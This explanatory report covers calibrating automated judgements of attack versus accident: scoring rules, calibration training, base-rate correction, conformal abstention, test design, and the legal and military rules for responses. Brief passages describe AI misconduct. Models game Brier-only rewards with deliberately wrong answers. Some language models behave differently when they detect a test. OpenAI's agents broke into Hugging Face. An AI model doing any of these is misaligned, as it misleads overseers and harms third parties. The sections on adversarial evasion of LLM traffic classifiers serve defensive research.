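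The Brier and logarithmic scores treat very small probabilities differently. If a system gives an attack a 1% chance and the attack occurs, the Brier score is 0.98 and the logarithmic score is 4.6. If the system had given it a 0.01% chance, the Brier score would barely rise, to 1.00, while the logarithmic score would double to 9.2. The logarithmic score is therefore better for penalising a system that dismisses rare attacks too confidently, though a single bad miss can dominate the average.

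Rewarding a system only for right answers does not teach it calibrated confidence. A system that estimates a 30% chance of attack will answer "not an attack" and be right 70% of the time. It earns the same reward whether it reports being 70% sure or 99.9% sure, although a 30% chance of attack would justify calling an analyst and a 0.1% chance might not.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that such scoring also rewards guessing over admitting ignorance. On a test of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although more than three-quarters of its answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. They propose penalising errors and stating the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and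 abstaining scores zero, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3 points, that threshold is 75%. An operator could likewise state the actual harm from a false alarm and from a missed attack in an agent's instructions, but the agent would still need a good estimate of its chance of being right to compare with the threshold.

### What calibration training has achieved

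Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer questions and state its confidence. The researchers removed some of the relevant paragraphs supplied with the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence.

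Calibration error here is the average gap between each group's stated confidence and its share of right answers, with answers grouped by stated confidence. An error of 0.20 means an average gap of 20 percentage points.

| Training | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, unfamiliar tasks | Calibration error, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
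| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right answers and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Calibration training almost eliminated calibration error on the trained task while barely reducing accuracy. On unfamiliar tasks, it halved the error, while rewarding only right answers worsened calibration. Merely telling the model rewarded only for right answers to reason about its uncertainty helped little, reducing its error on the trained task from 0.37 to 0.34.

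An average gap of 21 points is still too large for drastic decisions. If a system estimated a 91% chance of attack and that estimate was 21 points too high, the real chance would be 70%, below the 80% threshold for shutting down the plant in the earlier example.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, had models state their confidence in their reasoning as well as in their answers, and penalised confidence in reasoning that had led to a wrong answer. They trained a newer model, Qwen3-8B, on mathematics. Its calibration error on unfamiliar tasks was 0.17, compared with 0.22 using Damani and colleagues' method and 0.48 when training rewarded only correct answers.

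Better calibration did not always help separate right answers from wrong ones. After the same training, the older Qwen2.5-7B had a calibration error of 0.16 on unfamiliar tasks, but it assigned higher confidence to a right answer than to a wrong one only 54% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Qwen3-8B did so 69% of the time. Confidence figures like the older model's would be of little use to a security team, even if they were right on average.

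A badly designed calibration reward can also make a model less accurate. If the Brier score is the whole reward, a model can earn a perfect score by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence in it. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on the Brier score alone and on the logarithmic score alone, and its accuracy fell almost to zero in both cases.

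Adding a reward for right answers stops a model from giving deliberately wrong answers with 0% confidence only if the reward is large enough. With a reward of 1 and a Brier penalty of weight k, an answer that has a probability p of being right, given with honest confidence, scores p − k × p(1 − p) on average. When k is 1, this equals p², so an answer more likely to be right always scores higher. When k is 2, the score is negative for any p below one half, which is worse than the 0 a model gets for a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Tan and colleagues found the predicted behaviour on one dataset. Doubling the weight cut accuracy on the hardest questions from 20% to 10%, but on the easy ones only from 63% to 53%.

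A defensive system that names a cause and then states its confidence could learn to name causes it rates as almost certainly wrong, because it can choose which statement it will be scored on. Developers can avoid this by asking the system directly for the probability of attack.

All these experiments used small models and questions about mathematics or general knowledge. They show that the training works, but not that it would carry over to judging intent. The results on unfamiliar tasks are a reason to test judgements of intent separately.

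### Correcting for the base rate

Developers often train a classifier on equal numbers of attacks and faults, because a program that saw one attack in 1,000 cases would learn little about attacks. The resulting probabilities are then far too high for everyday use. The correction is:

corrected odds = stated odds × (real odds of attack ÷ odds of attack in training)

A stated probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. The training odds were 1 to 1, so the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 9. If one real anomaly in 1,000 is an attack, the corrected odds are 9 to 999, and the system should state about 0.9%.

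Some public datasets contain more attacks than faults. A widely used set of power-grid recordings from Mississippi State University and Oak Ridge National Laboratory (MSU/ORNL) has 55,663 attack samples (71%) and 22,714 natural ones, according to *Cyber-Physical Anomaly Detection in IoT-Enabled Smart Grids Using Machine Learning* (2026). If a well-calibrated model trained on this mix gave an anomaly a 90% probability of being an attack, the corresponding probability would be only about 0.4% in a setting where one anomaly in 1,000 is an attack.

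The correction is exact only if rebalancing changed the proportion of attacks the program saw but not what they looked like. Discarding faults at random meets this condition, but inventing extra attacks by blending real ones does not. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) reports that the correction failed after such blending, with calibration error rising from 0.090 to 0.096. This is a serious problem for defences because real attacks are scarce, which tempts developers to invent more.

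Another difficulty is that users of a general-purpose language model may not know what mix of attacks and faults it learned from. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) describes a way to estimate the model's implied base rate from its answers. But correcting for the base rate cannot change an answer of exactly 0%, because zero multiplied by anything is zero.

Correcting a system's predictions cannot strengthen weak evidence either. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) tested a reasoning-based system on hospital records in which the outcome to be predicted occurred in 2.3% of cases. Only 3.7% of the system's positive predictions were right, so a positive prediction multiplied the odds of the outcome by about 1.6. Adding a second model to correct the predictions raised the share that were right to 4.4%.

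### When nobody knows the base rate

The formula requires the real base rate, which security teams rarely know because they never discover some attacks and record others as faults. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) points out that standard corrections also assume the rate is known and constant.

A system can estimate the rate of attacks among anomalies from new cases whose causes are still unknown. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) describes a method that starts from the rate in the training data, uses it to correct each case's probability, re-estimates the rate from the results, and repeats. It warns that poor calibration can spoil the estimate. When attacks are rare, even a tiny error can do this. Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of other anomalies. Among 10,000 anomalies that include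 ten attacks, it should raise about 110 alarms. If it raises 160, the number of attacks may have risen to about 61. But a software update that raised the false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.5% would also produce about 160 alarms, with no extra attacks.

Investigating a sample of cases would separate the two explanations. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) does this for a medical model, using patients whose outcomes doctors already know, and notes that such a correction cannot work in real time. A defender in a crisis has the same problem, because the attack rate may change before anyone knows the cause of the first incident. Even an accurate new rate may not be enough if attackers have also changed their methods. More than one adjustment will then match the rate, as *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) explains for the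 general case, and the adjustments will give different results for individual alarms.

A system should therefore report its likelihood ratio separately from the base rate. With a ratio of 9, the chance of attack is 0.9% if one anomaly in 1,000 is an attack, 8% if one in 100 is, and 50% if one in ten is. Commanders could then see how much of a high estimate comes from the sensors and how much from their own belief that war is near.

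### When to abstain

A system that can ask for help has a third option besides acting and holding back. In the earlier plant example, a needless shutdown caused a loss of 200 units, and failing to shut down during an attack caused a loss of 50. If an engineer can settle the question with a loss of 5 units in time and delay, asking has a lower expected loss than holding back once the probability of attack exceeds 10%. Shutting down has a lower expected loss than asking only above 97.5%. The system should therefore ask between those two figures, whereas without the engineer it would switch from waiting to shutting down at 80%. The range shrinks if the engineer is slow or often wrong.

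This rule needs trustworthy probabilities. Conformal prediction needs less, because it turns any classifier's scores into a set of possible causes that contains the true one with a chosen frequency, such as 95%. It works like this:

1. Developers set aside cases with known causes that the classifier did not see in training, say 99 of them.
2. For each case they calculate 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true cause. A high number means that the true cause surprised it.
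3. They sort the 99 numbers and take the 95th smallest as the limit. Suppose it is 0.80.
4. For a new anomaly, the system lists every cause with a number of 0.80 or less, which means every cause with a probability of at least 20%.
5. If the list contains exactly one cause, the system reports it. Otherwise it abstains and passes the case to a person.

An anomaly with a 70% probability of being an attack, 25% of being a fault and 5% of being human error would produce the list "attack or fault", so a person would decide. The method works if new cases resemble the old ones. The new case's number is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it falls within the first 95 places 95% of the time.

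Conformal prediction guarantees how often its list of possible causes will include the true one across all cases, but not for each cause separately. If one anomaly in 1,000 is an attack, a system could leave "attack" off every list and still be right 99.9% of the time. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (Li, 2026) found this weakness in language models trained to classify network traffic. For some rare kinds of attack, the list contained the true label only 48% to 60% of the time, although the overall figure was close to 95%. Setting a separate threshold for each label raised the worst figures to 94% and 98%. But a separate threshold requires at least 19 known attacks of that kind at the 95% level, and at least 999 at the 99.9% level.

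### How an attacker breaks the promise

Attackers have good reason to make new cases differ from old ones. Li simulated this by randomly altering the features of network traffic that an attacker can control, such as the number of packets sent. On three sets of traffic, the share of lists of possible labels that included the true one fell from the target of 95% to 85%, 39% and 9%.

Calibrating on traffic altered in the same way restored the guarantee, and *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) also recommends calibrating on attacked inputs. But the resulting lists were often too long to be useful. On the traffic where the share had fallen to 39%, they contained on average more than four of the five possible labels, so nearly every case would go to a person.

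The repair also assumes that the attacker alters traffic at random. Li then simulated an attacker who could query the model, try 20 alterations and keep the most misleading one. The lists contained the true label 87% of the time for one model and 76% to 79% for another. No collection of past cases can represent the next one if an attacker can keep trying until the defence fails, because the attacker's cases don't follow a fixed pattern.

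The most successful defence was to ignore every feature the simulated attacker could change, directly or indirectly. With this defence, none of the attacker's 180 attempts had any effect, but accuracy on ordinary traffic fell by 7 to 14 percentage points. The defence works only against attackers who cannot change the remaining features, and Li tested it on only one set of traffic.

If a system abstains on ambiguous cases and refers them to people, attackers can also exhaust those reviewers by sending many such cases. Tests of the system should therefore count referrals as well as errors.

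### A test with matched accidents and attacks

A good test of how well a system judges intent would start with an accident and an attack that look identical. For example, a chemical plant's cooling pump stops at 3:10 a.m., two minutes after somebody used an engineer's account to change its settings. The test would include several versions of this scenario.

| Version | What happened | Evidence available on request |
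|---|---|---|
| Accident | The engineer typed a wrong value | The engineer confirms the change by phone |
| Attack | An intruder used the engineer's stolen password | The engineer was asleep, and the login came from an unknown computer |
| Attack that imitates an accident | An intruder made a plausible typing error from the engineer's own workstation during a night shift | The login looks normal, but the engineer denies the change and the workstation contains malicious software |
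| Cause unknown | One of the above | The engineer cannot be reached, and a routine clean-up has deleted the records |

The versions open with identical evidence, so nobody can tell them apart at that stage. If the instructions state that one such stoppage in ten is an attack, the right first answer is 10%. A system that averages 40% over many such stories is biased towards seeing hostility, and one that averages 2% is biased the other way. The psychologists' questionnaire could not reveal such a bias, because its ambiguous scenarios had no right answers. The test must include nine accidents for every attack to match the stated rate, because pairing each accident with one attack would make half the cases attacks.

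The system then requests evidence. A phone call might take five minutes and examining the workstation six hours, while the reactor keeps warming. In some versions, the attacker should also have forged the record the system is likely to request first.

The unknown cases test whether a system can leave the question of cause open. When the available evidence favours neither cause, the probability should stay near 10%, and the report should state that the cause is not established. The system must still choose what to do about the pump.

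A single total would hide the reason for a failure, so the test needs three scores:

| Score | What it measures | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Brier or logarithmic score after each new piece of evidence | Going from 10% to 1% after a search that found nothing because the records were missing |
| Evidence-seeking | Whether the requests could separate the causes, and how much time they took | Checking the pump again instead of phoning the engineer |
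| Action | Total cost of needless steps and missed attacks | Stating a 9% chance of attack and shutting down the whole plant |

Comparing a system's probability estimate with its action also shows whether it misjudged the evidence or took a step that the estimate did not justify.

### The closest existing datasets

The closest experiment so far is in *Stop Early, Stay Simple* (Rashid, Hira and colleagues, 2026). Its programs diagnosed faults and attacks on power equipment by reading one source of evidence at a time, such as electrical measurements, network traffic or logs, and deciding whether to request another.

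Rashid and colleagues used two datasets. On recordings from a digital substation at the Delft University of Technology, the best method was a simple one that kept reading sources until its uncertainty fell below a limit. It scored 0.93, where 1 is perfect and every type of event counts equally, and read only 57% of the sources. On the MSU/ORNL recordings, no method scored above 0.45. That dataset comes closest to matched cases, because some of its attacks inject false data that imitate real faults. According to *CRUPL* (2025), the dataset's 37 scenarios consist of 28 attacks, eight natural events and one period of normal operation, and the circuit breakers respond the same way to real and faked faults. Rashid and colleagues could not determine how much this imitation contributed to the low scores.

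On the MSU/ORNL data, adding random noise to the first source a program read made the program less accurate and also made it stop sooner, after reading 62% of the sources instead of 76%. An attacker who forged the first source might therefore make the program stop before it read the evidence that would expose the forgery.

ALERT-BENCH is closer to the proposed test in another way because a language model must search for its own evidence without seeing the labels. But its attacks and innocent events mostly trigger different rules, so they are poorly matched. *Data4Cyber* (2026), a set of recordings from local power grid control systems, has six attack scenarios but only one benign scenario, so it can't pair each attack with its own accident.

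Most labels in these datasets come from people who staged the attacks and knew when they began. Still, the Delft recordings do not show exactly when attacks that overload a computer start, so Rashid and colleagues had to label each recording of such an attack as a whole. In ALERT-BENCH, Tsegai and colleagues matched alerts to a list of recorded attack events and labelled every unmatched alert benign, so alerts from an attack step missing from the list would be labelled benign too.

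Data from real incidents are more realistic, but their labels are less certain. Ahsan and colleagues note that failures are infrequent and that the available records are unevenly divided between faults and attacks. Some records are also wrong. A dataset compiled in July 2017 would have listed the Saudi plant's first shutdown as a mechanical fault, and a system that correctly called it an attack would have been scored as wrong.

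### Why rare errors take 30,000 cases

Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that a system raises a false alarm in fewer than one in 10,000 non-attack cases. If the true rate is r, the chance of no false alarms in n independent non-attack cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. With r at one in 10,000, this chance falls to 5% when n is about 30,000, so the system must handle about that many cases without a false alarm. If it raises one, the total number of cases needed rises to about 47,000.

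If a system makes no errors on n test cases, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. ALERT-BENCH has 1,022 innocent alerts and 225 attack alerts, so even a perfect score would show only that the system raises false alarms on fewer than about one in 340 innocent alerts and misses fewer than one in 75 attacks.

If one anomaly in a million is an attack, even a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 would produce about 100 false alarms for every real attack, which may be too many. Showing that the false alarm rate is below one in a million would take about three million cases.

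The cases must also be independent, but in security data they seldom are. The Delft dataset as Rashid and colleagues prepared it has 5,838 one-second samples from only 79 recordings. If the samples in each recording are either all classified correctly or all misclassified, a perfect result would show only that the error rate is below about 4%. At the Illinois supercomputing centre, nearly all the alerts from successful attacks came from one break-in.

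Missile warning cannot supply enough cases in a reasonable time. Even at 2,500 routine warning conferences a year, collecting 30,000 cases would take 12 years. The military would have replaced much of the equipment by then, so the early cases would no longer describe the system in use.

### Simulations and near misses

A simulator can produce 30,000 cases in an afternoon, but the results apply only to the kinds of case its designers thought of. The designers of the American warning system, for example, probably would not have thought to simulate a device that replaced zeroes with 2s. If the simulated kinds make up 99% of real cases, and the system gives a false alarm in 5% of the rest, the missing 1% produces five false alarms per 10,000 real cases, even if the system made no errors in simulation.

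Simulation is better at finding errors than at showing that they are rare. Testers can search for the solar storm, stuck sensor or badly timed exercise that makes the system fail, and a single failure is informative even if the case is artificial. Testing language models is more complicated because some can detect that they are being tested and may behave differently in real use.

Records of near misses, in which a false alarm got past one safeguard and another stopped it, contain surprises that nobody would have invented. They can be combined with drills. Suppose the records show that a false attack reaches the screens in about one in 1,000 cases. Supervisors then show 30 different false attacks to crews who do not know it is a drill, and the crews reject all 30. This gives 95% confidence that crews accept fewer than about one false attack in ten, so the combined rate is probably below about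 one in 10,000. The 30 drills provide much of the evidence that would otherwise require 30,000 cases without an error, but only if whatever causes the real false alarms does not also mislead the crews.

Near-miss records must include dull cases as well as frightening ones to help estimate how often false alarms occur, which was NORAD's problem in 1980. A useful record of each alarm would include what operators could see at the time, what they concluded, and what investigators later found, including "cause unknown". Even good records will undercount attacks that everyone mistook for faults.

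Famous cases make poor tests for language models. A model trained on accounts of Stanislav Petrov's 1983 false alarm may repeat the known outcome without weighing the evidence for the five reported missile launches. Testers would learn more from an alarm that was never publicized, or from an altered version of a famous one in which the missiles are real.

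## What law and doctrine require before a response

A well-calibrated system can still do harm if its operators let it act on weak evidence, so someone has to decide how much evidence each response requires. Existing rules cover parts of that decision, but none sets a minimum probability of attack for a response. They govern how American intelligence analysts express uncertainty, when a state may use force in self-defence, how the American military builds autonomous weapons, and who may order a nuclear strike.

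| Rule | Does it demand evidence of intent? | How much evidence? | Whom does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence directive on analysis | Only indirectly, by making analysts consider rival explanations | No minimum, but analysts must explain their uncertainty | Agencies and their analysts |
| International law of self-defence | Judges looked for it in 2003, but lawyers disagree | Enough to prove an armed attack, with no stated percentage | States |
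| US directive on autonomous weapons | No | "Sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as intended | Commanders, operators and developers, who must build some limits into the machine |
| Nuclear pledges | No | None | Governments, politically but not legally |

### Likelihood and confidence

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies issued a badly mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. It was one of several estimates that used the language of confidence without explaining it, according to the National Intelligence University. That estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress to demand clearer statements of uncertainty, and common standards followed in 2007. The current version, Intelligence Community Directive 203, is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which officials have since amended. Analysts who express a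 likelihood must use one of two sets of terms:

| Probability | Term | Alternative term |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

Confidence describes how good the basis for a judgement is, including the quantity and quality of the sources and how well the analysts understand the topic. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because a reader could easily take "high confidence" to mean "very likely".

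An automated alert should report both the probability of attack and the confidence in that estimate, because confidence helps an operator decide whether to wait for more evidence. Suppose two alerts each give a 40% chance of attack, and shutting down the plant requires 80%. One alert is based on complete logs and three working sensors, and no remaining check is likely to move the estimate by more than a few points. The other is based on a single reading, and a phone call to the maintenance crew would move the estimate to either 5% or 90%. An operator who sees only "40%" cannot tell which alert to investigate further.

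Directive 203's likelihood bands are too coarse for automated defences. They run from 1% to 99%, but only one anomaly in 1,000 may be an attack, and a drastic step may require a 99.9% probability of attack. Alerts should therefore state likelihood as a number. Confidence is harder to check than likelihood because the usual scoring rules do not apply to labels such as "moderate confidence". Developers could still test whether low-confidence estimates change more than high-confidence ones as evidence arrives.

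The directive also requires analysts to assess plausible alternative explanations, particularly when an unlikely event could have grave effects, and to identify signs that would change their judgement. An alert that followed these rules might give a 40% chance of an attack, 35% of a sensor fault and 25% of a maintenance error, and then suggest a phone call to check. An intelligence agency that issued a program's output as its own analysis would presumably have to meet these standards, but a power station would not.

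### Proving who fired, and at whom

A state that uses force in self-defence has to prove that it was attacked. On 16 October 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, a missile hit the Sea Isle City, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag. Three days later the US Navy attacked Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf. The following April the American warship USS Samuel B. Roberts hit a mine, and the Navy attacked more platforms four days later. The United States called both operations self-defence. Iran sued under a 1955 treaty between the two countries, and the International Court of Justice (2003) ruled on the dispute in the Oil Platforms case.

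The judges put the burden of proof on the United States. The American claim failed unless the evidence established that Iran was responsible, so the judges did not have to decide whether Iran or Iraq was the more likely culprit.

The judges found the evidence insufficient to show that Iran had fired the missile. The United States had no fragments of it, and the satellite pictures of the alleged launch sites were too unclear. A Kuwaiti officer had seen a missile pass overhead but testified ten years later, and the Arabic version of the statement did not give the missile's direction. Shipping publications had blamed Iran, but the judges did not know what the publications had relied on. They warned that many reports may come from a single source, in which case they are no stronger as evidence than that source. Likewise, two alarms that depend on the same broken sensor are no stronger as evidence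 than one.

The evidence on the mine was better. Naval teams had found other mines nearby whose serial numbers matched those of Iranian mines. The judges called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and noted that both countries were laying mines at the time. They never stated what probability would have been enough. Suppose that, before considering the serial numbers, Iran and Iraq were equally likely to have laid the mine, and that the match was 20 times as likely if Iran had laid it. The probability of Iranian responsibility would then be about 95%, but a government that acted on that evidence might still lose in court.

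The judges also considered whom the attacks were meant for. They reasoned that even if Iran had been responsible for every incident before the first American attack on the platforms, a missile fired from more than 100 kilometres away could not have been aimed at one particular ship. They also found that the United States had not shown that anyone laid the mines "with the specific intention" of harming American vessels. This standard is demanding and slightly odd, since anyone who mines a busy shipping lane intends to hit some ship. *The Oil Platforms Case* criticises the Court's treatment of self-defence as inadequate.

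Force must also be necessary, and judges at the International Court of Justice called this test "strict and objective", with no room for a government's discretion. American forces had attacked one platform as a "target of opportunity". The judges rejected the American justification by fourteen votes to two, according to the court's *Oil Platforms Decision of the Court* (2003). Iran still received no compensation, because the judges found that the attacks had not breached the treaty's guarantee of trade between the two countries.

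### Does an honest mistake excuse force?

The Oil Platforms judges did not decide how the law treats a government that honestly and reasonably, but mistakenly, believes it is under attack. The same court might have faced that question over Iran Air flight 655, but Iran and the United States settled the case in 1996.

The argument for excusing such mistakes is that nobody can act on facts they could not have known. Criminal law in many countries takes this view of a person who hits someone they mistake for an attacker. The European Court of Human Rights applied it to government agents in *McCann v United Kingdom* (1995). British soldiers in Gibraltar had shot dead three members of the IRA, wrongly believing that they could set off a bomb. The judges accepted that the soldiers had honestly believed this, with good reason. But they found, by a narrow majority, that Britain had violated the right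 to life, partly because those running the operation had not allowed enough for errors in their intelligence. By the same logic, an organisation might be responsible for what a screen showed even if the operator was blameless for trusting it.

The argument against treating a mistaken strike as lawful starts from the UN Charter, which permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", not merely if a government thinks one has. If the strike were fully lawful, the innocent country it hit would arguably have no right to defend itself. Treating the mistake as an excuse rather than a justification would avoid that result. The strike would still be wrong and the attacker would owe compensation, but a court could judge it less harshly than deliberate aggression. This seems the better view, because the government that can improve its sensors would pay for the error.

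Mistakes are more likely in cyber operations and harder to excuse. Attackers can forge clues, as they did at the 2018 Winter Olympics, and route attacks through other people's computers. But once defenders have shut an intruder out, they usually have time to investigate, so a government that strikes back within the hour cannot easily call its mistake reasonable.

Lawyers also disagree about whether a cyber operation must be intended to cause harm to count as an armed attack. The *Tallinn Manual* (2013), a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts thought the answer depends on the operation's scale and effects, regardless of intent. On that view, a spying program that accidentally wrecked a power grid could qualify, which is hard to reconcile with Oil Platforms, where the judges looked for a specific intention. The victim would still have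 to show that force was necessary, which is difficult when the damage was accidental.

Most intrusions fall far short of an armed attack. A state may answer another state's unlawful intrusion with countermeasures, which are acts short of force that would otherwise be illegal, such as disabling a server abroad. The UN's International Law Commission warned in its 2001 commentary on state responsibility that a government takes countermeasures at its own risk if its assessment is wrong. An automated counterattack on the wrong country could therefore be unlawful even if the software's evidence had looked good. Tracing an intrusion to a country also does not establish that its government was responsible. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, belonged to a private company, and there is no sign that the American government directed them.

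### What the Pentagon requires of autonomous weapons

The Pentagon has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". As War on the Rocks points out, this does not require a human in the loop. A commander might exercise that judgment beforehand, by deciding where to activate the weapon and against which targets.

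Testers must try the weapons in realistic conditions against adaptive opponents, look for unexpected behaviour, and check after any software change that critical safety features still work. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the limits its commander intended must break off or get further input from the operator. The directive requires developers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", but it sets no maximum error rate and leaves officials to decide what is acceptable.

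The directive also does not require anyone to determine an opponent's intent. Its definition of a failure covers software errors, human error, jamming and enemy deception. This makes sense for designers, because a missile that hits an airliner does the same harm whether a fault or a decoy misled it. Operators still need to distinguish faults from enemy action, because jamming may mean that an attack has begun.

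Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. Operator-supervised defensive systems are exempt if they target equipment and protect bases or crewed vehicles from attacks that leave little time to respond or come in large numbers. A similar exemption covers systems that defend uncrewed vehicles. The operator must be able to stop the weapon before it does unacceptable damage, and the general rules on testing and human judgement still apply.

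This exemption makes sense for a ship facing a dozen missiles, but it concerns defence against attacks, and it may be unclear whether there is an attack. The Patriot crew that shot down a British jet in 2003 nominally supervised their weapon but had too little information to correct it.

The directive does not cover cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapons. A program that labels an aircraft hostile might therefore not have to pass these tests if a separate system does the firing. *Defining Autonomy*, from the research institute CSIS, proposes treating the whole chain of software, from sensor data to the decision to strike, as a weapon system in its own right.

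On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the 2023 text within 90 days and a review every year, so a newer version may have replaced it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) promises systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable". Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) worried that a rapid revision could shorten testing or weaken human judgement. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden-era policies, told Breaking Defense that there was "a lot more continuity here than change". A Senate committee has approved a bill that would write the phrase about human judgement into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Under the 2023 text, the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

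### Human control of nuclear weapons

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form that humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues list the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan, but not Israel or North Korea. The promises are political, and the agreement that Presidents Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, for example, is not binding.

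In a 2022 working paper submitted to the UN, the United States, the United Kingdom and France promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, in wording quoted by Shanahan. The wording is unusually broad, and "informing" seems to cover warning systems. But the three governments did not promise that the people involved would receive accurate information. A draft of an American declaration on military AI had similar wording, which was left out of the final version.

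People were in control throughout the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, so a pledge of human control would not have prevented them. A leader who ordered a strike because a display was full of random 2s would still have kept that pledge. To govern the quality of warning information, states would have to make other promises, such as giving leaders the sources, likelihood and confidence of every warning, and not treating an attack as confirmed until independent sensors agree. Shanahan would at least require officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure would make a leader more cautious, but the leader would still need to know how often the program is wrong.

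### Demanding more evidence for more harmful steps

Existing rules barely cover the steps between noticing an anomaly and using force, where most automated defences operate. A graduated rule would require more evidence for responses that are more harmful or harder to undo.

| Response | Examples | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Logging and reversible containment | Saving records, isolating one office computer | A low probability of attack, such as 2% |
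| Disruption | Shutting down a plant, locking thousands of accounts | A high probability, supported by independent evidence |
| Irreversible or outward action | Firing a missile, disabling a server abroad | A high probability, independent evidence, and a person who has reviewed the rival explanations |

The levels depend on how much harm a needless response could do, since a needless log entry does almost none and a needless missile can kill people. Requiring independent evidence as well guards against a program that reports a 99% chance of attack because of one broken sensor.

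Sorting responses into levels takes care. Isolating a computer is easy to undo in an office but perhaps not in an operating theatre. Starting a bomber's engines is also easy to undo, but another country may see it and respond, so it should count as an outward action. Scale matters too, because a program that locks accounts one at a time can end up locking out a whole company.

Directive 203 offers a model for the human review. The reviewer would list the plausible innocent explanations, the evidence for and against each, and the quickest way to tell them apart. On the USS Vincennes, the list would have included an airliner, and checking the altitude on a nearby console would have made that explanation more likely.

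### Delay, evasion and habit

An attack may do more damage while a person reviews the planned response. Suppose a ten-minute review lets a real attack do 20 units of damage, but catches 80% of false alarms and never rejects a real one. If a needless shutdown does 200 units of harm, the review is worthwhile only when the probability of attack is below about 89%. Above that, the plant should shut down at once. If a needless response would do 20,000 units of harm, as an irreversible one might, the review is worthwhile up to about 99.9%. This is a good reason to require human review only for irreversible and outward actions.

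Some irreversible defences, such as intercepting a ballistic missile, cannot wait even a minute. For these, people can review the rival explanations in advance and allow automatic fire only at targets unlikely to be confused with anything innocent. Patriot's broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles should have failed such a review, because a jet descending to land could meet them. Advance review can still miss mistakes that nobody anticipates. Patriot also classified an American fighter as a ballistic missile, which its designers presumably had not expected.

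An attacker who learns the requirements can try to stay below them, for example by taking many small steps that each look like a fault, or by disabling a second sensor so that confirmation never arrives. International law has a similar weakness, since the Oil Platforms judges held that a series of incidents, even taken together, fell short of an armed attack. Defenders can respond by assessing events as a series, treating the loss of a sensor as an anomaly, and investigating some low-scoring events at random. If they investigate 5% of such events, an intruder who needs 40 low-scoring steps has an 87% chance of triggering at least one investigation.

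If the threshold for containment is low, attackers can also trigger containment deliberately so that a company blocks its own customers. A cap on automatic blocking limits the damage, as it does with mistaken account lockouts, but slows the response to a large attack.

Reviewers may also approve by habit whatever the machine proposes. Shanahan warns that people are especially prone to over-trust machines when time is short, the evidence is ambiguous and stress is high. If reviewers approve by habit, requiring their signature would add delay without adding safety. To guard against this, they could write down the best innocent explanation before they see the program's estimate, and they should have evidence from sources other than the program. Unannounced drills with planted false attacks would show whether this works. If reviewers approve a response to 15 of 20 false attacks, they are catching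 only a quarter of the errors, and the organisation should not rely much on their approval.

### Asking the suspect

The party under suspicion often has the best evidence about its own intentions. A bare denial is weak evidence, because attackers also deny attacks, but an explanation that the defender can verify may be strong evidence. Suppose 70% of innocent parties could provide one within ten minutes, such as a launch notice published the week before, and only 5% of attackers could fake one. If an attack seemed 50% likely before the defender asked, a verified explanation would lower the probability to about 7%, and failure to provide one in that time would raise it to 76%.

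The caller should ask for facts and actions, such as turning an aircraft round or stopping a company's AI agents. Asking only "was it you?" is less useful, because the other party may not know. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July 2026, OpenAI still thought it might be a victim of the break-in that its own agents had carried out.

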